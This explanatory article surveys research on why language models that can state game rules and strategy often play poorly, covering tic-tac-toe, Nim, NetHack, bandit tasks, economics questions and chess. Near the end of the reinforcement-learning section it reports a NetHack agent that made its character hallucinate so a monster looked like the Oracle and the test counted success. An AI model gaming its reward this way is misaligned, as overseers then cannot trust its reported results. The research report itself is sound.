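# Knowledge and ability in language models: whether knowing about a game leads to playing it well

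## Knowing a game and being able to play it

Large language models are computer programs that learn to write text from a very large body of existing text. Many can explain the rules of chess, list its standard openings, or write a sensible beginner's guide to a video game, but some of these models have played the same games badly.

In Connect Four, two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns, and the first to line up four wins. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 play it. Each model won all ten of its games against an opponent that moved at random, so the models could follow the rules. None of them won any of their ten games against a search program of moderate strength. They lasted about ten moves on average, while a game played perfectly by both sides runs to the 41st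 move, at least twenty for each player. Rada and Lisý did not test the models' knowledge of strategy, but the game is old and written guides to it are common.

Knowledge of a game is what a model can correctly state about the game's rules, facts and strategy when asked. Ability is how well the model plays, measured by its results in the game. The knowing-doing gap is the difference between how often a model states the right action and how often it takes that action. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest form of the gap, in which a model writes out a correct method for solving a problem, even a correct algorithm, and then fails to carry it out.

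### How a language model learns and plays

Developers train a language model in stages. They start with a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and feed it text from books, websites, forums and code. The network repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment, and a procedure adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Later stages use example answers, human ratings, and tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. For a popular game, all this training data will probably include rulebooks, strategy articles, arguments between players and sometimes records of complete games. The weights normally stay fixed after release.

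To play a game, the model needs a harness, which is software that connects it to the game and controls what it remembers. On each turn, the harness sends the model the current state of the game, the model writes out some reasoning and then a move, and the harness passes the move to the game. In PlyBench, test software by Rada and Lisý, one adapter translates the game engine's positions and moves into a common format, and another turns that format into text for the model. If the model's reply contains an illegal or unreadable move, PlyBench records a failure rather than a loss.

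The harness has to supply the memory because a model keeps nothing between calls except what the harness sends back. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes two errors in keeping track of a game. A model may confuse the current position with games from its training data and give an answer that would have been correct in those games. A model that plays the first few moves of a board game against itself may also produce a game in which pieces vanish or appear between moves.

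### Knowing that and knowing how

Philosophers were arguing about well-informed bad players long before language models existed. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but he might still play stupidly.

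Ryle saw two ways a player could know the maxims of a game and still play badly. The right maxim may not occur to him when he needs it, or it may occur to him but not help, because he fails to see that it fits the position or cannot work out how to apply it. Giving him a further maxim about when to use the others does not help, since he would have to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something cannot be defined in terms of knowing that something is true. He also allowed that a skilful player may never have put a maxim into words and might not recognise one if he heard it.

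Most philosophers accepted the distinction for decades. Then Stanley and Williamson (2001) argued in *Knowing How* that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, illustrates their account with a cyclist, Hannah, who knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if she knows, of some particular way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride, and knows this "under a practical mode of presentation". An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* shows why the last condition matters. A swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truly tells a pupil that the pupil could swim that way too. The pupil believes it, and so has a true answer to the question of how to swim, but would still drown. On Stanley and Williamson's view, the pupil knows the right fact but does not know it in the practical way.

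Defenders of this view answer the regress by pointing out that people often act on a fact without contemplating it first. Someone who knows that the knob opens the door can turn it on the way out while thinking of something else. Critics object that nobody has made clear what a practical mode of presentation is, and that the idea may presuppose the skill it is supposed to explain. Carlotta Pavese has proposed a more definite version, modelled on computer programs, in which representing a task practically means having it broken down into steps that one can already execute.

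Both camps accept that a person can repeat correct instructions without having the skill, though they disagree about what that person is missing. So whichever camp is right, anyone testing a language model has to measure how well it plays separately from how well it explains the game.

Psychologists draw a similar line between declarative knowledge, which people can put into words, and procedural knowledge, which shows in performance. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (Conway-Smith, 2026) builds on Paul Fitts and John Anderson's account of skill, in which a learner begins by following explicit instructions slowly and with effort, and practice gradually turns them into fast if-then routines. After brain surgery, a patient known as HM could form no new memories of facts or events, yet over ten trials he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. But according to the Stanford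 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, HM needed to hear the instructions again before each trial, which suggests that his skill drew on both kinds of knowledge. A language model with fixed weights has no close counterpart to this practice, and what it learns in one game is available in the next only if the harness carries it over.

### One move at noughts and crosses

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is simple enough that a reader can follow a rule from its statement to a move. The squares here are numbered 1 to 9, left to right and top to bottom. X has taken the centre (5) and the top right corner (3), O has the top left corner (1), and a model playing O moves next.

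```
O | 2 | X
4 | X | 6
7 | 8 | 9
```

The relevant rule is to take the empty square in a line when the opponent holds the other two. To apply this rule, the model first has to read the board correctly, from a picture or from text. It then has to find which of the eight lines has two Xs and a gap. Here that is only the diagonal 3, 5, 7, whose squares are far apart when the board is written out row by row. The model also has to put this rule ahead of others it could quote. "Take a corner" is decent general advice, but following it by taking square 9 would lose the game. Last, the model has to output square 7 in the form that the harness accepts. If rows and columns are numbered from zero, the answer is row 2, column 0, and a model that chose the right square but wrote it as row 3, column 1 would make an illegal move.

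Suppose O does take 7. X now ought to stop O at square 4, but plays 9 instead.

```
O | 2 | X
4 | X | 6
O | 8 | X
```

X threatens to complete the right-hand column at 6, so under the blocking rule O should play there. But O can win at once by playing 4. If O blocks instead, X takes 4 and the game ends in a draw. O has then missed the win by following a rule that is true and fits the position.

The program that generates the answers for *TTT-Bench* (Mishra, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a ranking of this kind. A player should win if possible, otherwise block, and otherwise make a fork, a position with two winning threats at once. The test includes only positions where one of these three rules determines the right move. The rules are not quite enough for perfect play. When X has two opposite corners and O has the centre, O has to choose a side square, because taking a corner lets X make a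 fork.

Models have failed at several of these steps. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) describes a game in which Gemini 2.0 Flash overlooked an open win and GPT-4o did not properly block its opponent's threats. In Rada and Lisý's tests, GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model, gave an illegal or unreadable move in 8 of its 100 games against a perfect opponent. Against a weaker opponent the number rose to 23, perhaps because imperfect play leads to positions that are rarer in the training data.

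A model can also read a position well but fail to act on what it has read. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, 2026) examined the internal workings of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss during games with hidden information. The models' internal representations of the hidden state were considerably more accurate than what the models reported in words, though brittle. If the models had acted optimally on this internal information, their results would have improved in about 95% of games. A quiz may therefore understate the information a model holds, and the model may fail to use much of that information when it plays.

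By 2026 the best models had nearly mastered noughts and crosses. Rada and Lisý had nine models each play 100 games against a perfect opponent, so a draw was the best possible result.

| Model | Draws | Losses | Illegal or unreadable move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 91 | 9 | 0 |
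| Qwen 3.5 122B | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 84 | 16 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 76 | 22 | 2 |

More reasoning led to much better play. GPT-5 nano chose a best move 73% of the time on its lowest reasoning setting and 88% on its highest, where it wrote about seven times as much text per move. Its weights and whatever it had learned about the game were the same at every setting.

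The form of the knowledge seems to matter too. Rada and Lisý also tested Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of stones from one pile and whoever takes the last stone loses. Nim has a formula for working out who wins with best play. A player writes the pile sizes in binary and checks whether every column has an even number of ones. If so, the player to move loses against best play, except near the end, when no pile has more than one stone. The test began with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, or 001, 011, 101 and 111 in binary. The columns have two, two and four ones, so the first player loses against best play. Six of the nine models never missed a best move against the perfect opponent. Rada and Lisý suggest that applying a known formula may be easier for a model than checking a board for lines, blocks and forks.

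### Contamination and unseen games

A language model can do well on a test because it remembers the tasks from training. This can happen when the training data is contaminated, meaning that it contains the test tasks or close variants of them. The model may give the right move in one position because it saw that position and its answer in training, then fail on the next, which it has not seen. Mishra and colleagues built their test partly because well-documented board games carry a high risk that models have already trained on the test material.

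One remedy is a held-out test, whose tasks the organisers keep from developers and out of training data. Test sets vary in how secret they are. Organisers publish a public set in full, so anyone can study it or train on it, deliberately or by accident. They keep a semi-private set unpublished but send its tasks to commercial models running on their makers' computers, so a company could in principle keep a copy. A private set never leaves the organisers' control, and they use it to test only systems that they can run themselves without internet access. This usually excludes the strongest commercial models, because their makers do not hand over the weights. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, has another reason for hiding tasks, because he defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

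An unseen game is one that the model cannot have learned about in training, because it is new, secret or nearly undocumented. This makes it a stricter test than a hidden task such as a set of hidden chess positions, where the model can still use everything it learned about chess in training. Once somebody publishes the game's rules and sample positions, however, later models may train on them.

### Four ways to test

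The most direct test is to question the model and then let it play. The question has to concern the same decision as the move, since a model may recite the blocking rule without recognizing that it applies to the current board. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) used a similar design on economics problems about rival shops that choose locations and prices. Another model graded each answer separately for naming the right principle and for carrying it out. On three problems that required inference from market data, GPT-4.1-mini named the principle in 30% of its answers and carried it out in none. GPT-5-mini named it in 37% and carried it out in 18.5%.

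Singh then told the models to state principles and make predictions before deciding. Both of GPT-5-mini's rates came to 25.9%, and Singh counts the gap as closed. But the rate for naming the principle had fallen to reach that figure, and the grader still recorded a mismatch in 14.8% of the answers. The two rates can be equal even when some answers name the principle and fail to use it, as long as others succeed without naming it. Even careful measurement of a gap does not show what caused it. The model may have ranked two rules wrongly, or chosen the right square and mistyped it.

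Testers can instead alter a familiar game. If a model depends on remembered positions, a disguise should hurt it. Rada and Lisý disguised noughts and crosses as a game in which players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The two games are the same underneath, as this arrangement of the numbers makes visible:

```
2 | 7 | 6
9 | 5 | 1
4 | 3 | 8
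```

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. A harder version adds five to each number, and another uses a story about crossing a river in three jumps.

Most models played the number game about as well as the ordinary one, or better. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite found a best move 96% of the time in ordinary noughts and crosses and 99% with the raised numbers, although only a quarter of its reasoning summaries named noughts and crosses. Its rate fell to 70% in the river story. Rada and Lisý conclude that faulty recall cannot explain all the errors, which seems fair. But the disguises do not prevent recall, because a model can recognise the game and use what it remembers without mentioning this in its summary. A drop also doesn't prove that the model was relying on memory, because the disguise itself adds work. GPT-5.4 wrote more than four times as much per move for the river story as for the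 ordinary board.

A model cannot rely on memory of a game it has never seen. Mishra and colleagues invented three relatives of noughts and crosses, including one played on two adjoining cubes, where four stickers on the same face win. DeepSeek-R1 answered 89% of questions about the ordinary game correctly and 59% of those about the cubes. o3-mini scored 80% and 52%, but it did slightly better on a double board, also new, than on the ordinary one. Both models date from early 2025 and had one attempt at each question. Success on such a game is good evidence that a model can work from rules it has just read. Failure is harder to interpret, because the cubes are both unfamiliar and harder to picture, and either could have lowered the scores. Results from people equally new to the game would help separate these two effects.

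Failure on an unseen game may also have little to do with knowledge. A model that plays from screenshots can mistake a wall for a door. If the harness has dropped the early part of a long game, the model may no longer have a record of what a switch did fifty moves ago. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that a pianist who has lost her arms still knows how to play the piano. A tester can check for such causes by supplying the same state as text or by giving the model a full record of its earlier moves. Changing the harness alone can change a score substantially.

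In the remaining design, the model plays repeatedly and researchers look for improvement. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 people with four kinds of language-model agent that store lessons from earlier games. The games were Four in a Row, a small version of Othello, and CircleCat, in which the player places walls to trap a cat. Each game has a move that tempts beginners. In Othello, it is flipping as many discs as possible this turn, which often leaves the player with few good moves later.

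Guo and colleagues first had a program give every legal move a value. A position counts as a trap if the best move beats the tempting one by more than a set margin. Their measure of trap avoidance is then

trap avoidance = (trap positions where the player's move is worth more than the tempting one) ÷ (all trap positions).

The human players, students who had not played these games recently, typically improved on this measure within their first ten games. They improved on other measures too. For example, all 12 people who played Four in a Row agreed with a strong solver more often in their last three games than in their first three. The agents played 128 games of each kind, but their gains were noisy and often disappeared.

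Guo and colleagues distinguish four obstacles from the records of play. An agent may miscalculate what its own move will do, such as where a disc will land in Four in a Row. It may predict the result correctly but misjudge how good it is. It may write down a sound principle, such as keeping its options open in Othello, but not use it to rule out moves. Or it may store many lessons and keep making the same kind of mistake. A tester cannot tell from a flat learning curve which obstacle is responsible, and a rising curve can reflect a better memory system around an unchanged model.

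Some memory systems do help models play better. Rada and Lisý had GPT-5 nano review every move after each game of noughts and crosses and periodically condense the reviews into about twenty general rules. After 100 practice games, the model drew 87% of its games against the perfect opponent, compared with 82% for a version that stored only moves and final results. Noughts and crosses has so few positions that a stored lesson soon becomes useful again. Rada and Lisý leave open how well the method would work in larger games.

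## NetHack and small decision games: models that state the right move and make another

NetHack is a computer game from 1987 in which the player explores a dungeon of more than 50 levels. To win, the player has to find the Amulet of Yendor deep in the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. On the way, the player fights or avoids monsters, looks after equipment and searches for food. The traditional display is a map made of text characters, with an @ sign for the player and letters for the monsters. A winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

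NetHack builds new levels for each game, so nobody can memorise the map. A player whose character dies has to start again in a new dungeon. Since one mistake can end a long game, players have written a great deal of advice, much of it on the NetHack Wiki. They know, for example, that writing "Elbereth" on the floor frightens many monsters. Even with this help, a person can take years to master the game. A language model has probably read much of the same advice, but has to apply it to dungeons that nobody has written about.

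### BALROG

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) is a standard test for language models that uses NetHack and five easier games. In BabyAI, the model moves through a small grid of rooms and follows instructions such as to go to a ball and then pick up a key. Crafter is a survival game similar to Minecraft, TextWorld is a set of text adventures, and Baba Is AI is a puzzle game where the player changes the rules by pushing blocks of words. MiniHack consists of short tasks that use NetHack's rules.

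On each turn of NetHack, the harness sends the model a description of its surroundings, a text map, and its status and possessions. It also sends the game messages and descriptions from recent turns, up to 16 observations. The prompt lists the possible actions with a few tips, and the model replies with one action. If the action is invalid, the harness reports this and makes a default move.

Some NetHack winners finish with a few hundred thousand points and others with several million, so Paglieri and colleagues built a different measure from records of human games. For each dungeon level, they calculated how often players who reached it went on to win. They did the same for each experience level, which reflects how strong the character has become. A model's progress is the higher of the two percentages, with the start of the game counting as 0% and a win as 100%.

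A score of 2% therefore does not mean the model has completed 2% of the dungeon. It probably also overstates the model's own chance of winning, because a model that hurries downstairs with a weak character gets at least as much credit as a careful player who reaches the same depth.

In 2024 the models did reasonably well on the easiest games. GPT-4o completed 78% of the BabyAI tasks. In NetHack, the best of 13 models, o1-preview, averaged 1.57% progress over five games, and seven models scored zero. The strongest NetHack program still used rules written by hand.

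### Rotten food and the first staircase

GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food in NetHack, although it correctly described rotten food as very dangerous when Paglieri and colleagues asked about it in a separate conversation. They then quizzed seven models on the effects of eating rotten food, eating too much, and climbing the stairs on level 1, which takes the character out of the dungeon and ends the game. They also asked whether it is wise to make a monster invisible or to pray to an angry god. They graded by hand whether each answer was accurate and whether the model concluded that the action was a bad idea, then checked whether the model avoided the action in play.

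The table shows the results for the food and the stairs. A "yes" for a conclusion includes answers that were only partly right.

| Model | Concluded that rotten food is a bad idea | Avoided it in play | Concluded that leaving level 1 is a bad idea | Avoided it in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | no | yes | no |
| GPT-4o mini | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | yes | yes | no | no |
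| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | yes | no | no |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | no | no | no |
| Llama 3.2 11B | yes | no | no | no |
| Llama 3.2 90B | yes | no | yes | no |

The rotten food result is a clear mismatch, since all seven models reached the right conclusion and five ate the food anyway. The staircase is a weaker example because four of the six models that left the dungeon had also given the wrong conclusion in the quiz, so they may not have known that leaving was a mistake. Only GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B gave the right advice and then left anyway.

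Even the rotten food result has several possible causes. NetHack does not label an old corpse as rotten, so the player has to remember how long ago the monster died, and the harness kept only a short history. A model could know the rule but not realise it applied to the corpse in front of it. The prompt also included advice to eat when hungry, which is sound but conflicts with the warning about old food. Finally, the harness required an action straight away, whereas the quiz let the model write out an answer. The model with the best NetHack score, o1-preview, was also the one built to reason at length before replying.

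### NetHack scores since 2024

Newer models do better, especially with more help from the software around them. The main figure that Paglieri and colleagues publish on the official BALROG leaderboard is an average over all the games, so a model can rank high without playing NetHack well. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at the individual NetHack games released with the leaderboard. The best, by GPT-6 Astra, reached 20.61%.

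The way a model sends its moves greatly affects how well it plays. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) wrote 78 small programs, called skills, for common tasks such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster. When the model chooses "explore", the program makes the individual moves and returns control to the model when it finishes or something unexpected happens, such as an injury. GPT-5 reached dungeon level 4 in 3% of its games when it chose single moves and in 84% when it chose skills.

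GPT-5 had the same weights in both conditions, so what it had learned about NetHack cannot alone explain its poor results with single moves. But the skills also contain their programmers' knowledge. A program for fighting monsters has some tactics built in, which the model can use without having to think of them.

The skills did not cover every situation, but GPT-5 could sometimes handle the others when it was also allowed single moves. In one game, a guard found it in a vault and demanded that it drop its gold, which no skill did. After several useless calls, GPT-5 dropped the gold with a basic command, followed the exit corridor and went back to exploring with a skill.

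Fox and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 coding tools and a complete log of its play, which it could search with programs. Its best first game reached 25.66%. It then played four more games, keeping the log. Over ten such series, the best of the five games averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% for the same model without the log. All five games used the same random seed, so at least the start of the dungeon was the same each time, and some of the improvement may have come from remembering that dungeon.

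| Model | How it played | Games | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | BALROG harness, single moves | 5 | 1.57% on average |
| GPT-5 | single moves | 32 | 1.78% on average |
| GPT-5 | ready-made skills | 32 | 4.64% on average |
| GPT-5.2 | Glyphbox, a harness made for NetHack | 37 | 12.56% at best |
| GPT-6 Astra | official leaderboard | 5 | 20.61% at best |
| GPT-5.6 | coding tools and full log, first games only | 10 | 25.66% at best |

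Average scores can't be compared with best games, because one lucky dungeon can produce an unusually good result. With single moves, though, GPT-5 averaged little more than o1-preview had two years earlier. The scores in the 2026 studies show that models play better, but neither study was designed to repeat the quiz, so it is unclear whether models still eat food that they would call dangerous.

### Choosing between buttons

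A game of NetHack contains thousands of decisions, so a tester can hardly ask about each one. A bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, repeats the same decision, and a formula gives a good answer to it. The player has several buttons, each with a different average payout, and has to earn as much as possible in a limited number of tries. Pressing the button that has paid best so far brings in money now, but another button might pay more on average.

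Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave this task to Gemma2, a family of Google models from 2024. Their sample prompt has five buttons. Green has given rewards of 0.3 and 0.24, blue 0.1, orange −0.5 and red 0.5, and nobody has pressed yellow. A greedy player would press red, but red's reward came from a single press and may have been luck, and yellow could be the best button.

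The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, deals with this by giving a bonus to buttons that the player has rarely tried. In a common version,

value = average payout so far + √(2 ln *t* ÷ *n*),

where *t* is the total number of presses so far and *n* is the number of times the player has pressed this button. After the five presses above, the values are:

| Button | Presses | Average payout | Bonus | Value |
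|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0 | unknown | unlimited | unlimited |
| Red | 1 | 0.50 | 1.79 | 2.29 |
| Blue | 1 | 0.10 | 1.79 | 1.89 |
| Green | 2 | 0.27 | 1.27 | 1.54 |
| Orange | 1 | −0.50 | 1.79 | 1.29 |

The rule picks yellow. As the player presses a button more often, its bonus shrinks, and the average payout matters more.

Schmied and colleagues told the largest model, Gemma2 27B, to write out the UCB rule, calculate the values and then act on them. It played 64 bandit games of 50 presses each. They counted its reasoning as correct if the button with the highest value in its calculation was the right one, which happened 87% of the time. Yet with correct reasoning, the model pressed the right button in only 21% of cases. In 58% it made the greedy choice, which they define as the button with the highest value among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives this figure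 as 64%.)

This is stronger evidence of a knowing-doing gap than the BALROG quiz, because the model worked out the answer to the decision it was about to make. But the mistake is specific, since under these definitions the greedy button and the right button can differ only while the model has not tried every button. So the model was avoiding untried buttons even after its own calculation had picked one.

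Two further experiments support this reading. With 20 buttons, the larger Gemma2 models were bad at gathering information about payouts, trying only about 45% of the buttons in 50 presses. But Gemma2 27B could use that information once it had it. When Schmied and colleagues made it press every button once at the start, it did almost as well as the UCB rule.

Schmied and colleagues also tested whether models repeat what they see. They wrote histories of random button presses and repeated the last press up to 100 times, regardless of its reward. The smallest model, Gemma2 2B, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time. They suggest that this comes from training on text, where continuing a pattern is often the best prediction. Gemma2 27B did so only 14% of the time, so repetition alone cannot explain why it went against its own calculations. They expected their findings to hold for larger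 models but left the most advanced ones to later research.

### Naming a principle and carrying it out

In the bandit task, the model only had to press the button it had named. Other problems take more work once the principle is clear. Singh's questions about rival shops are based on a 1929 model by the economist Harold Hotelling, in which customers weigh price against distance. If the inconvenience grows with the square of the distance, shops do best far apart, contrary to what many people expect.

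The models answered questions rather than running shops over many turns. In one question, a model had to infer a rival's costs from the rival's prices. It is easy to say that prices reflect costs, but calculating the costs correctly takes several steps. GPT-4.1-mini gave 135 answers to questions of this kind across five versions of the prompt. It named the right principle in 37 of them and carried it out in one.

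GPT-5-mini did better, but each version of the prompt produced only 27 answers to these questions, so the differences rest on small counts:

| Instruction to GPT-5-mini | Named the principle | Carried it out | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Commit to a framework first | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Look for contradictions | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| State principles, predict, then decide | 7 | 7 | 4 |
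| Argue against the answer | 6 | 2 | 6 |

The two rates are equal in the fourth row because the model executed correctly two more times, and named the principle correctly three fewer times, than with no extra instruction. With so few answers, this could easily be chance. When the model looked for contradictions, there were even fewer mismatches, but mainly because it named the principle only four times.

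Singh thinks GPT-4.1-mini fails because it cannot do the calculations at all, while GPT-5-mini can do them but organises them badly. Results on another question give some support to the explanation for GPT-5-mini. The models saw how much a one-dollar discount increased a café's share of customers at two distances, and had to say whether walking costs rose with distance or with distance squared. GPT-5-mini often made the right comparison and then gave the wrong classification. The older GPT-4.1-mini scored about twice as high on this question. Both models come from OpenAI, and Singh left tests of other companies' models to later work.

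### From internal information to a move

The evidence that models hold more information about a game than they report comes from Sobotka, who tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three games in which players must guess something hidden. In the simplest, two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same time, and the model has to work out the opponent's habits. The second is a small version of poker with three players and 20 cards. In the third, The Chameleon, all but one of the players know a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, then they vote on who does not know it.

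Just before the model chose a move, Sobotka recorded the numbers in its middle layers, then trained a simple formula called a linear probe to predict the hidden fact from them. Sobotka also asked the model for the fact directly, and the probe was more accurate than the model's answer in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the usual kind of probe was unsuitable and Sobotka used a rougher method.

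To check whether the probe was solving the problem itself, Sobotka trained a similar formula on the facts in the prompt alone. It did nearly as well as the probe on the opponent's habits, so the probe's success there is little evidence about the model. But it did little better than chance at identifying the opponent's type or finding the equilibrium, the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching. For those two tasks, the model's layers contained information that could not be derived from the prompt by the simple formula.

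The models still gave too much weight to the first and most recent rounds, and over a long game their estimates moved further from what the evidence supported.

A player with good information also has to use it to choose a good move. Suppose move A earns a player 4.2 points if the opponent plays A and 10 if the opponent plays B, while move B earns 9.6 and 7.9. If the opponent plays B three quarters of the time, A earns an average of 0.25 × 4.2 + 0.75 × 10 = 8.55 points, and B earns 8.33. A model has what Sobotka calls a belief-action gap if its internal state contains the correct estimate but it plays B.

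The models would have done better in nearly all games if they had acted optimally on the information that the probes found, though this result doesn't show by how much. In the example above, the mistake loses less than a quarter of a point. Sobotka found that the models based their choices partly on the letter labelling each action, preferring one letter to another regardless of the payoff. When Sobotka changed the numbers inside a model to represent a different belief, its choices changed only slightly. Writing the belief into the prompt had a stronger effect, but the models still did not consistently earn more.

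That last result suggests that the models also had trouble working out which action followed from a belief. In the A-or-B game, the prompt asked for only the letter of the chosen action, which left little room for the calculation. Sobotka ran some tests on more advanced commercial models, but could not examine their internal numbers because their makers do not give access to them.

### Comparing the explanations

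Habit fits some of the evidence well. Gemma2 2B copied frequent actions, and the models in Sobotka's study favoured certain letters. Habit might also explain the mistake of eating rotten food, since eating when hungry is usually right, but nobody has tested this.

Misreading the game is a better explanation when the model has a lot to keep track of. When Paglieri and colleagues added a picture to the text description, GPT-4o's average over the BALROG games fell from 32% to 23%, although the pictures did not reduce what it knew about the games. (The average without pictures also included TextWorld, which has no pictures, but GPT-4o did worse in BabyAI, Baba Is AI and Crafter too.) In the bandit task, by contrast, Gemma2 27B had the full history in text and usually calculated the right answer from it, so misreading cannot be the main problem there.

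Having too little room to reason is probably another cause. With ten buttons, the larger Gemma2 models tried 65% of them when they could write out their reasoning and about 25% when they could not. But this also doesn't explain why Gemma2 27B sometimes wrote down the right button and pressed another. Those cases show a weak link between the model's answers and its actions, possibly because it had read a lot about such decisions but never practised making them.

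### Practice through reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and its weights are adjusted to make choices that earned high rewards more likely. Schmied and colleagues used it to train Gemma2 2B and 9B. The models wrote out their reasoning before each action, and training reinforced both. They lost five points for any reply without a valid action.

Both models earned more after training. With ten buttons, the 2B model ended up trying about 12 percentage points more of them, after trying fewer early in training. It also copied frequent actions less, but still did so when one button filled most of the history. An extra reward for pressing a new button raised the share of buttons tried further, from about 50% to 70%. In a separate experiment, models trained on 32,000 examples of play by the UCB rule did about as well as the rule.

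The gains in noughts and crosses were larger. Gemma2 2B's average score against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, with a win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Against a strong search program, it went from losing almost every game to drawing on average. It needed a list of the legal moves in its prompt to play this well. Rada and Lisý found that by 2026 the best models hardly ever lost at this game.

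Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap. Their results clearly show better play, but they measured the gap on Gemma2 27B, which they did not train. The smaller models they trained may have become better at acting on what they knew, or they may have learned new things about the task.

Cupiał and colleagues tried the same approach in NetHack with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 4B. The reward was the increase in the game's own score, and the models chose actions without writing any reasoning. After training, Qwen's average progress rose from 0.29% to 1.94% with single moves, and from 1.49% to 4.36% with ready-made skills. GPT-5, without this training, had similar results in the same software, at 1.78% and 4.64%. GPT-5 is far larger and almost certainly knows more about NetHack, so practice seems to have made up for much of Qwen's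 missing knowledge. Qwen reached 5.25% when it learned to imitate games played by a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, before training on the reward.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to earn the reward without playing well. Martin Klissarov and colleagues used a language model's judgements of what looks like progress in NetHack to reward a separate game-playing program. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that when they tested the program on finding the Oracle, a character who lives in the dungeon, it succeeded in 40% of its attempts, far more often than earlier programs. But it had learned to make its character hallucinate, which causes NetHack to display monsters as other creatures. When a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, the test counted the task as complete.

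## Chess: playing from a vast written record

Chess players have written down their games for centuries, and websites now publish millions of new ones. A game record is a list of moves. Letters a to h name the columns of the board, numbers 1 to 8 name the rows, and a capital letter names the piece (N for knight, B for bishop, K for king), with no letter for a pawn. One well-known opening begins:

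```
1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5
```

White moves a pawn to e4 and Black answers with a pawn to e5. Each side brings out a knight, and White's bishop goes to b5.

A chess record consists of actions, written in the same form a language model uses for its own moves, while a NetHack guide gives advice that a player has to turn into actions. Learning from chess records is therefore closer to watching games than to reading a manual.

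### Predicting the next move

Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, got the OpenAI model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to play chess by giving it the record of an unfinished game to continue. The record's header named the players as Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen and gave them very high ratings. After "1. e4", the model continued with "e5", a standard reply. A small program then added the opponent's next move and prompted the model again.

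Most published games are reasonably good, so a likely next move is usually a decent one. A model's ability to produce legal moves is harder to explain. "Nf3" gives the square where the knight lands but not the one it left, and the record never shows the board. To predict legal moves reliably, the model has to work out where every piece stands from all the earlier moves, and avoid moves that would let the opponent capture the player's king.

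Predicting a game differs somewhat from trying to win it. In a joke opening called the Bongcloud, White brings the king out on the second move, which is a terrible idea. When Carlini tried it, the model brought its own king out too. Carlini guesses that people who play the Bongcloud are rarely serious and that their opponents often copy it. In another game, Carlini's colleague castled on the king's side, which players write as "O-O". The model added "-O", making it "O-O-O", which means castling on the queen's side.

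### Where the record runs out

A model can memorize the first moves of a popular opening. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) examined how long memorized moves could last by simulating 50 games in which both sides chose among the three best moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program. They looked up every position in a database of more than 2.7 million games by strong players. The database contained most early positions, but after about move nine the games reached positions it did not contain. Coverage was lowest around move 30, when about 20 pieces were left on the board. Some popular openings, though, have known moves beyond move 30.

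Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model on 16 million known games, which made it possible to check whether the model was repeating them. In a sample of 100 games the model played, by the tenth move of each side every game had reached a sequence of moves that did not appear in the training data. A model that plays a whole game well must therefore be doing more than repeating stored games.

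### A strong text model and weaker chat models

Chess ratings, called Elo ratings after their inventor, predict results. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as a half, a player's

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) ÷ 400)).

A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. Ratings from different websites or groups of players are not directly comparable, because a rating depends on who else is in the group.

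In September 2023, Slatton estimated gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating at around 1800, the level of a good club player. The model beat a Stockfish setting that Slatton put at 1700, lost respectably to one at 2000, and made no illegal moves. Carlini also saw none in several thousand moves. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a rating of 1755 for the model, based on games against other programs on the website Lichess.

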